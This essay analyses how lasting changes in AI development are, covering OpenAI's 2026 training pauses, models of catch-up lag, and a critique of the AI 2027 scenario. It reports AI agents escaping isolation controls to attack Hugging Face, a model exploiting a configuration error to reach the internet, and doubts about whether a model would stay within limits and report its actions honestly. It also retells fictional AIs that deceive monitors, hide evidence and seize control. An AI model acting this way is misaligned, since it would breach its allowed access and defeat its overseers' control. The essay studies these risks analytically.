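If another company had released the first reasoning model a few months later, laboratories would probably still have reasoning models by 2026, but the details would depend on which company it was. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought and charged up to $200 a month for full access, while DeepSeek offered R1 free, as The Pragmatic Engineer reported, and published both the model and the method. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had stressed a culture of openness in interviews discussed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*. If DeepSeek had come first, every competitor could have started from a published, working method, and a Chinese company would have had the early lead. Google or Anthropic might have kept the method secret, as OpenAI did.

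The first successful design can also become the standard. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each filed for a patent on the integrated circuit in 1959. Kilby joined the parts with fine wires, but Noyce printed the connections onto the chip, which made it much easier to manufacture. The industry built on Noyce's design.

Developers of reasoning models face a comparable choice about whether to keep the chain of thought readable. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. A company that cared only about correct answers could have left the reward out, and others might have copied its unreadable format. That would be easier to reverse than the move of Germany's air hub because companies train new models every few months, but a company that switched back would still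 have to accept the loss in performance.

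## Pauses and leads: whether a delay in AI development is made up or grows

OpenAI released o1 in 2024, but in 2026 it held back several models more capable than o1. It stopped part of its training twice and cancelled one release, while its competitors kept launching new models. If OpenAI made up the lost time, the effects of the pauses washed out. If it didn't, it stayed a few weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, or fell further behind as rivals used their better models to build the next ones.

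### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI also suspected that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

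Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of computing jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to safer systems. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

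Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down and that the two companies might have different release schedules. Anthropic also made a partial pause of its own that year, so it is a poor benchmark for OpenAI's delay.

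Despite OpenAI's new security measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This pause was broader than the August one because it also stopped staff from running the most advanced models internally. It ended on 1 October after 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*), so for three weeks outsiders could not know that the pause was over.

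### Is there a lasting delay?

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September because tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on the planned October date. But GPT-6.2 may have been more capable than the cancelled model, in which case the delay in capability was shorter than the delay in the release.

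The training pauses are harder to see in the release dates. OpenAI's website lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the 11-day pause. A company can keep releasing models it has already trained, so a pause in training may not affect its releases until much later.

OpenAI's position among its competitors hardly changed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

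Anthropic then briefly moved ahead. In November, its Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that it also scored 69.9 percent on a coding test, compared with 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but one setting lower it tied with its main rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

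These rankings show no lasting lag, but they would be unlikely to reveal one of a few weeks. First place changed several times that autumn anyway, and Anthropic's own pause may have hidden some of OpenAI's delay. Without its pause, OpenAI might have been ahead in November instead of roughly level, but nobody can check this.

Some changes to OpenAI's working methods outlasted the pauses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company now trains its most capable models without internet access and intends to continue until it has better safeguards. It also runs automated monitors that check what its models are doing, and these use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor.

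### Why a pause might undo itself

The usual argument that a pause in AI development would undo itself relies on "hardware overhang" as the restoring mechanism. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train models with far more computing power than anyone used before. AI then progresses extremely fast, or even jumps, as it catches up.

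This catch-up growth would be a problem for people who want a pause for safety. As *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains, safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next arrived. If catch-up growth were certain, it might be better not to pause and to hope that a shortage of computing power kept progress smooth.

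To find out how likely a surge would be, AI Impacts looked at other technologies that depend on one crucial input, as vehicles depend on engines. If overhangs are common, some of these technologies should have stalled while the input kept improving, then improved suddenly when work resumed. AI Impacts concluded that there were no good examples.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. John Cobb drove at 394 miles per hour in 1947, and his record stood into the 1960s. By then jet engines had improved greatly, and drivers using them raised the record to 600 miles per hour by the end of 1965. The next increase of 163 miles per hour took another 32 years. According to a reply in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, this was a partial overhang, but the fast growth did not last and few people put much effort into the technology. The same reply discusses the US Navy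 between the world wars, when treaties limited the building of warships. It reports nothing similar in the other great powers' navies, and adds that the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on technology.

Another reader, commenting on AI Impacts' website, suggested that AI may differ from most technologies, which advance only as fast as people research them, so that little accumulates when the research stops. AI may depend mainly on computing power, which the commenter expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

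AI Impacts' search is weak evidence either way, because few technologies have stopped for years while their main input kept improving. The commenter is probably right about computing power during a short pause by a single company, since other companies keep buying chips. But chipmakers design and build AI chips because AI developers order them, so they would invest less during a five-year worldwide ban, when nobody could train a better model. The overhang argument is therefore stronger for pauses like OpenAI's than for the worldwide ban that AI Impacts describes.

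### The cost of a twelve-month pause

A developer's "effective compute" is its computing power multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. The developer then stops all work on algorithms for twelve months but keeps adding compute at the usual rate.

At the end of the year its effective compute is 5 times the starting level instead of 15 times. Without the pause, it would have reached 5 times the starting level after

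12 × ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 7.1 months.

It is therefore 12 − 7.1, or about 4.9 months behind. More generally, if compute grows by a factor c a year, efficiency by a factor a, and the pause lasts T months, then

lag = T × ln a / (ln a + ln c).

The cost of the pause depends on what stops.

| What stops for 12 months | Growth in effective compute that year | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Work on algorithms | 5 times | 4.9 months |
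| Growth of compute | 3 times | 7.1 months |
| Both | None | 12 months |
| Only the training of new models | 15 times | None, once the first new model is ready |

The last row is an extreme case of overhang, in which nobody sees a better model for a year and then one arrives with a whole year's progress. In reality, developers learn a lot from training each model, so they would lose some time even then.

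This calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth rates return to normal after the pause, and that chips keep arriving even though less research needs them. It also assumes that researchers do not save up ideas during the pause, since using them later would shorten the lag.

It also leaves out progress made elsewhere. If other laboratories publish their methods and the developer gets half of the year's efficiency gain that way (a factor of √3, or about 1.7), the lag falls to 2.4 months. The developer can read the other laboratories' papers within days of a pause, but it can't recover the experiments it would have run itself.

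The growth rates are round numbers. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the lag rises from 4.9 to 6.3 months. If efficiency grows threefold but compute only doubles, it rises to 7.4 months. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is a sign of fast progress, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so the decline doesn't measure efficiency growth alone.

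OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in all. If all its work on algorithms had stopped for that time while its compute kept growing, the original rates would imply a lag of about ten days (25 × 0.41). The actual lag could be shorter, because much of its research continued, or longer, because the largest run waited longer and the security work took up engineers' time. A lag of this size would be very hard to detect from release dates.

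The monitoring is a larger burden than it seems in comparison. If it increased the computing needed for all of OpenAI's work by 20 percent, the company would get only 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much useful work from the same chips. At fifteenfold growth a year, making up the difference would take 365 × ln 1.2 / ln 15, or about 25 days. OpenAI would stay about 25 days behind as long as the monitoring required the extra 20 percent, and would fall further behind only if the percentage rose.

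### The same lag can mean a larger gap

These examples assume that growth rates don't depend on how good a developer's AI already is. But better AI may help researchers build the next model faster. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = A^(1−b),

where A is a developer's capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The number b sets the balance between progress getting harder and AI helping more. If b is 1, capability grows at a constant speed, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If b is 0, every doubling takes the same time. If b is −0.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last.

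Suppose one developer starts at 2 and a competitor at 1. Solving the equation gives these results after one unit of time.

| | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | 5.4 | 23.3 |
| Follower | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Leader divided by follower | 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Follower's lag in time | 1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The leader had twice the follower's capability at the start. After one unit of time it has 1.5 times as much, still twice as much, or 5.8 times as much, depending on b. (With b at −0.5, the leader's capability would become infinite after about 1.4 units. Nothing real can do that, so the equation must fail before then.)

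In each column, the lag in time stays constant. The follower takes 1, 0.69 or 0.59 units of time to get from 1 to 2. From then on it repeats exactly what the leader did, because its speed depends only on its own capability, so it reaches each later level the same amount of time after the leader.

A pause has the same effect as a late start. Suppose a developer starts at 1 and immediately pauses for 0.1 units of time. It stays 0.1 units behind where it would have been, but the loss of capability depends on b and on when we measure it.

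| Capability lost because of the pause | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 unit of time | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| After 1.8 units of time | 4% | 10% | 56% |

So two people who agree on b can still disagree about whether a pause washes out if they measure its effect differently. When progress is speeding up, a pause delays the date AI reaches a certain level by a fixed amount, but it has a compounding effect on how the company compares with its competitors on a given day.

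How large a gap looks also depends on the scale. Epoch's index has no natural zero, so a score of 166 does not mean 2 percent more capability than a score of about 163. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, because changing the units does not change the date on which each developer reaches a given level.

The follower can catch up in time only if something other than its own capability speeds it up or slows the leader down. The follower might buy more chips, learn from the leader's published methods or benefit when the leader pauses. If b is 0 and the follower's growth rate is 20 percent higher than the leader's, it catches up after about 3.5 units of time. In the twelve-month pause example, the outside input was compute, which kept growing while the research stopped and so made up 7.1 of the 12 months.

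Outside inputs can also lengthen a lead. A leader with more customers can buy more chips, and a company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research that competitors cannot match. Competitors then fall further behind in time as well, reaching each successive level of capability after a longer delay.

### Does AI speed up AI research enough?

Whether b is above or below zero depends on how much AI contributes to its own development. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, guessed that if AI took over AI research completely, there was about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Progress that fast suggests that b would be negative, at least for a while. But these estimates assume research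 that no longer needs people, so they can't be used as estimates of b today.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues address the present more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They trace the loops through which better AI leads to still better AI and estimate the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

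Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10 percent improvement in AI makes research 5 percent more productive, an elasticity of 0.5, and that this leads to a further 3 percent improvement in AI, an elasticity of 0.6. The product of the elasticities is 0.3, so each improvement leads to another 0.3 times as large. The original 10 percent is followed by 3 percent, then 0.9 percent, and so on, adding up to about 14 percent. If the product were 1.1, the 10 percent would be followed by 11 percent, then 12.1 percent, with each round larger than the last. In the growth equation, b is positive when the product is below 1 and negative when it is above 1.

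Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but that they seem to be getting stronger. If they are right, OpenAI paused when losing a week still did fairly little harm to its position. The same pause would do more harm once acceleration could sustain itself.

Fast progress alone does not show that this has happened. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Rising difficulty can also end a period of self-amplification, so b might be negative for a few years and then turn positive again.

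The same paper shows that a whole field can amplify its own progress even if no single company does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three companies, and a 10 percent improvement at any one of them leads to a further 4 percent at the same company and 3.5 percent at each of the other two. A company working alone gains 10 percent, then 4, then 1.6, and so on towards zero. If the companies share their improvements, the gains in each round, added across all three, grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1 and keep growing. A company that pauses in such a field still receives improvements from the others, so it loses less time than it would if it worked alone or the others stopped sharing.

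The companies' own measures are better evidence of their models' capability and use than of the strength of these loops. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. The rating is a judgement of what the model can do, not of how much faster OpenAI's research now goes. Stewart also mentions Epoch's finding that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. But a company could double its spending on coding agents and get only slightly more useful research if its researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish.

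*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists experiments as a limit, along with compute, energy, data and human decisions. It also separates two claims that people often treat as one. Better AI may not help with the parts of research that hold up progress, and more research may not produce better AI. Because these two effects multiply, a weakness in either one weakens the whole loop, however strong the other is.

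Epoch has tested how much of its own work AI can do. In October, its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet replace its staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

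Software suits AI better. Anthropic told reporters that one of its engineers had asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and that the model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself or other helper agents for eight days and produced one that runs on a laptop. Anthropic was describing its own product, but its account suggests that AI can complete long projects when a computer can test the results. Epoch's tasks often require judgement about what a reader or colleague needs, which is harder to test automatically.

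Cunningham and colleagues allow for this difference by separating narrow from broad capabilities. AI might get much better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. The blogger thezvi sees something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. If the feedback is strong only for narrow capabilities, a company that pauses could face a growing gap in benchmark scores but a much smaller one in the work that customers pay for.

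AI can also shorten pauses. In September OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that tried to break out of its training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, and OpenAI resumed training after dealing with those weaknesses. The company expects its models to do most of its security work soon. If they do it well, the next pause may end sooner, but OpenAI would have to trust the same kind of system that led it to pause.

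## How scenario writers argue that a change lasts: AI 2027 and the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed it by days or weeks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional decision to slow down that matters far more. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, until October 2027, then splits into two endings at a single vote in a ten-member committee. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other, people keep control of AI and begin to settle the solar system.

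By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better and faster than any person. Some of the company's researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind.

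In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members have to switch, because one switch would produce a 5–5 tie. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the vote to slow down by public pressure and the members' own fears, but the members face the same pressure in the race ending. Even so, a switch by two wavering members is a believable minimal change to the scenario.

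### What follows the vote

In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 slightly, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Once OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, Agent-5 controls what evidence reaches the committee, and officials who think they are beating China keep giving it more freedom. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange a treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 secretly serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

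Kokotajlo and colleagues argue for most of these steps. They explain, for example, why nobody corrects the mistake. The AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to follow its work or on its side. Each month without a disaster makes the people who gave warnings less believable, and each grant of trust makes the next one easier, so the divergence compounds through feedback.

The argument that the change lasts is weakest in November 2027. China has fallen three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning, and the President nods. People could probably still switch the AI off in December, so a different answer from the President could have reversed much of what the committee decided in October. AI 2027 dismisses that possibility in a few lines.

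In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Several dozen outside researchers join the company and question isolated copies. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 for Agent-4. As DeepCent closes the gap, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five American rivals to OpenBrain. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power slowly restores OpenBrain's lead. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence that follows its instructions. Safer-4 makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, and the Americans stay in charge.

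Here the race with China is a restoring mechanism, since it pushes OpenBrain back towards the risk it has just refused to take. In the scenario, the transfer makes up for the lost time by raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. But according to a footnote, this works only because the rival companies cooperate, accepting token payments and bringing no lawsuits.

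AI 2027 more or less assumes that the safety research succeeds. OpenBrain's researchers try many training methods, read the models' reasoning to see which ones produce the right goals, and find one that does with Safer-2. Safer-3's reasoning is already harder to read. When Safer-4 arrives, some staff beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The company faced the same decision in October, but this time it carries on, and the AI happens to be trustworthy.

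The team also wrote the two endings in different ways. According to an appendix, they wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore the most likely route to a good result, which may be quite different from what would most likely follow a vote to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people keep control in 30 of 100 cases after a vote to slow down and in 5 of 100 after a vote to race. A vote to slow down would be well worth winning, but people would still lose control after it in 70 of 100 cases, and *AI 2027* has no branch where that happens.

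At a coarse level, the vote changes little. In both endings, superintelligence exists by mid-2028, robots fill special industrial zones, and Consensus-1 enforces a treaty between America and China. At a finer level, "humans keep control" means that a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials keeps control.

### Objections and revisions

Kokotajlo has since admitted that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He was commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from his own organisation, AI Futures Project, by an author named only as Steven. In it, Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. After its shutdown, it spreads around the world. More than a dozen countries shelter it, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war. OpenBrain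 also has two American rivals only a month behind. The AIs still end up negotiating, and humanity survives under a treaty that Consensus-1 enforces.

Steven was surprised that the story came out so close to the original slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings and found problems with both. He says he can't tell whether the resemblance reflects something real or his own lack of imagination, since he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

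The endings may also be similar because Steven made AI slightly easier to align and the American government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Both changes help humanity, so they may have offset the harm from Agent-4's resistance. To isolate the effect of resistance, he would have to keep everything else the same. The endings are also only broadly similar. The American side receives most of the resources in space in the original, but a quarter in Steven's version, where misaligned AIs keep the rest.

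Kokotajlo thought the sequence of upheaval and treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. The exercises are only modest support, since the same team wrote the original scenario.

In Steven's story, an AI's change to hospital software kills four patients, and the public outrage prepares the government to act months later against Agent-4. A reader objected that the deaths would make headlines for a day before the public moved on. The real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tests this objection. Although it was a break-in at a company rather than deaths in a hospital, OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks. But OpenAI was the company responsible, so its reaction is little guide to what voters would do.

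In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the AI 2027 team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034. The team shortened its forecasts again later that year. In his scenario, Steven replies that 2027 was the team's most likely year, never its median forecast. More importantly, he says, the story would run much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends on how fast AI improves once it is doing the research.

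This is a fair defence of the fork against a change of date, but not against a change of speed. *AI 2027* says the rise from research engineer to an AI better than humans at everything could plausibly take up to five times as long. In the race ending, people could still take back control for less than three months after the vote. At a fifth of the speed, they would have about a year. Elections, new evidence or another leak could intervene in that time, so the committee's vote would settle much less.

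The team's recent work deals with the restoring mechanism that the slowdown ending left in place. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that on 9 July 2026 the team called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, a member of the team, wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Their new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes such a deal, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. If both countries slow down and can check on each other, neither has to rush to catch up. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, say it is also meant to keep "the whole thing reversible". They describe the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

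### Could anything last that long?

Both endings of *AI 2027* become permanent within a few years, although hardly any political arrangement in history has been permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this record is a poor guide to the future. He disputes the view that, short of extinction, the effects of anything we do now will wash out in the long run. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball eventually settles in one slot.

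MacAskill thinks that rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot choose the next generation's values and cannot build institutions that stay faithful to their aims. Advanced AI could remove all three limits. He imagines a dominant government that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, and puts that AI in charge of the robots that serve as soldiers and police. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working AIs learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant.

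The government would not need to achieve all this at once. If its leaders can secure their power for ten years, they can use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

MacAskill's historical examples are better evidence that rulers want permanence than that they can achieve it. Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed Mass. Pol Pot purged Cambodia of his opponents, but a Vietnamese invasion overthrew him in 1979. MacAskill could answer that Mary died and Pol Pot had a stronger neighbour, and that an AI-run world state, which nobody has built, would have neither problem. That is a good answer if such a state is possible.

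The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from the opposite expectation. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), he models a difference that would persist if undisturbed, then lets later events cancel it. He calls these exogenous nullifying events, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes two types. A later catastrophe might destroy what somebody had saved, or some other cause might have produced the same benefit anyway. For example, if the first laboratory to invent reasoning models had not done so, a second might have invented them a few months later.

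If such events arrive at a constant rate of r a year, the probability that the difference survives for t years is

exp(−rt).

At 1 percent a year, 37 percent of the expected effect remains after a century. The chance that the effect survives a thousand years is about 1 in 22,000.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on a public health programme, which would add an expected 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation. If civilisation will eventually spread through space, the research has the higher expected value as long as r is below about 0.0135 percent a year, or less than one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average. The astronomer Martin Rees estimated in 2003 that humanity had an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.69 percent a year, roughly fifty times that threshold.

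This doesn't defeat the case for the research, because nobody knows r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero. After a thousand years the average chance of survival is still about 50 percent, almost all of it from the possibility that r is zero. Tarsney finds that the case for long-term projects looks robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He leaves open whether anyone should make decisions on that basis.

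In Tarsney's terms, MacAskill claims that r will fall. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every fifty years. The yearly rates then add up to 0.01 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.72, over all future time, so the chance that the change is never undone is exp(−0.72), or 49 percent.

| Chance that a difference survives | r stays at 1% a year | r halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 58% |
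| 200 years | 14% | 51% |
| 1,000 years | 0.005% | 49% |

The falling rate makes only a modest difference in the first century, but it means that an effect that lasts two centuries will very probably be permanent. So a scenario writer who wants a permanent ending has to explain why reversal keeps getting less likely.

*AI 2027* offers such an explanation for Consensus-1. Under the treaty, both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only the shared AI. Once each has replaced 30 percent, a country that breaks the treaty has to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's, and each further replacement puts a cheater at a greater disadvantage. This is a valid reason for r to fall, but it applies only after the replacement has begun. By then, the fate of humanity has already depended on several doubtful steps.

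A change can also last a long time without mattering. Tarsney points out that if someone buried a non-corroding object deep underground today, it could still be there in a million years, but it would make no difference to anyone.

### A procedure for scenario writers

Anyone who wants to argue that a change in a scenario lasts can work through six steps.

1. Fix the level of description. State which outcome is supposed to differ, in how much detail and by what date.
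2. Name the likeliest restoring mechanism and explain what stops it.
3. Estimate how often a substitute trigger would arrive. Count only those that would have happened, and come to people's attention, without the original event.
4. Ask who would foresee the change and act against it, and whether they would have the power and the time.
5. Look for feedback or lock-in, anything that makes the change harder to reverse the longer it continues.
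6. Write the strongest rival branch, with as much care as the one you believe.

The attack on Hugging Face makes a good trial, because people are still arguing about what to do in response to it.

### If OpenAI's agents had not attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some of their safeguards reduced, when the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (OpenAI, 2026). At first people believed one or two agents were responsible. In late August, the research institute METR found that about 700 had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

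Calls for a slowdown followed, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI also twice paused some of its training. The question is whether these or similar events would have happened by the end of 2026 without the attack.

As with the archduke's survival, much depends on how the attack fails to happen. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, and decided to let the test continue. If they had stopped the test, OpenAI might have investigated the message board and quietly repaired the weaknesses. Alternatively, the test could have continued and the agents could have failed to find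 a way out in July.

These two changes would probably have had different effects. CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, and that OpenAI blamed its models' alignment as much as its security. If the agents had failed in July, the behaviour and the weaknesses would have remained, and the same agents, or more capable ones, could have tried again in August. An investigation in June would have removed at least some of the weaknesses, so it would have been more likely to make a lasting difference. The rest of this example assumes that the agents failed.

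#### Would another incident have taken its place?

Other incidents, involving Anthropic, Google and an Australian government portal, had already occurred, so in one sense there were plenty of other possible triggers. But most of these incidents became public only after the attack, and perhaps because of it. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. After a competitor discloses an incident, a company has good reason to search its own records and less to fear from publishing what it finds. Without the attack, the other incidents would still have happened, but they might have stayed secret, in which case they couldn't have prompted a public letter.

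As with the reasoning models that followed o1, dated records would help. Anthropic's incidents count as independent triggers if the company had found them and decided to publish them before 21 July, but not if it began looking afterwards.

Secrecy has limits, however, because a company may report a break-in to its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible. Another break-in might have become public in the same way.

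The result of the trigger-rate formula from the Sarajevo case depends heavily on publicity. Suppose, for illustration, that agents cause a serious breach every two months, and that one in four would become public and cause as much alarm as the July attack. The probability of at least one such breach within six months is then 53 percent. If only one in twelve would, it is 22 percent. Counting every incident known by the autumn as a likely substitute would give a much higher probability, but it would treat some effects of the attack as evidence that the attack made no difference.

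#### The letter, the essay and the pauses

Some calls for a slowdown did not depend on the attack. The *AI 2027* team published theirs on 9 July, before anyone outside had heard of the attack. But that team had been worried for years, and it is less certain that the head of a leading AI company would have made a similar appeal without the attack.

Amodei had reasons to write his essay besides the attack. It also claimed that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and he could have made that claim anyway. Without the attack, though, he might have published later and to a cooler reception. Sam Altman, whose own company had just lost control of several hundred agents, quickly agreed with him in public.

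A joint letter depends more on the occasion, because many people have to be willing to sign it at about the same time. If the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" were already collecting signatures before mid-July, the attack can at most have brought them more. If they started afterwards, then without the attack a similar letter might have followed some later incident, or there might have been none that year.

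OpenAI first paused in response to both the attack and its suspicions about Astra's hacking ability. Without the attack, it would still have had those suspicions and might still have restricted Astra's release. But it would have had no proof that the isolation had failed, and so less reason to stop training while engineers moved work to safer systems.

In September a model reached the internet again, despite the new security measures, and OpenAI paused for the second time. Without those measures, a model would probably still have escaped, since escaping would have been at least as easy. But a pause would not have been likely, because OpenAI might not have noticed the escape, or might have treated it as staff had treated the alert in June.

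#### Who would have acted, and what would have lasted?

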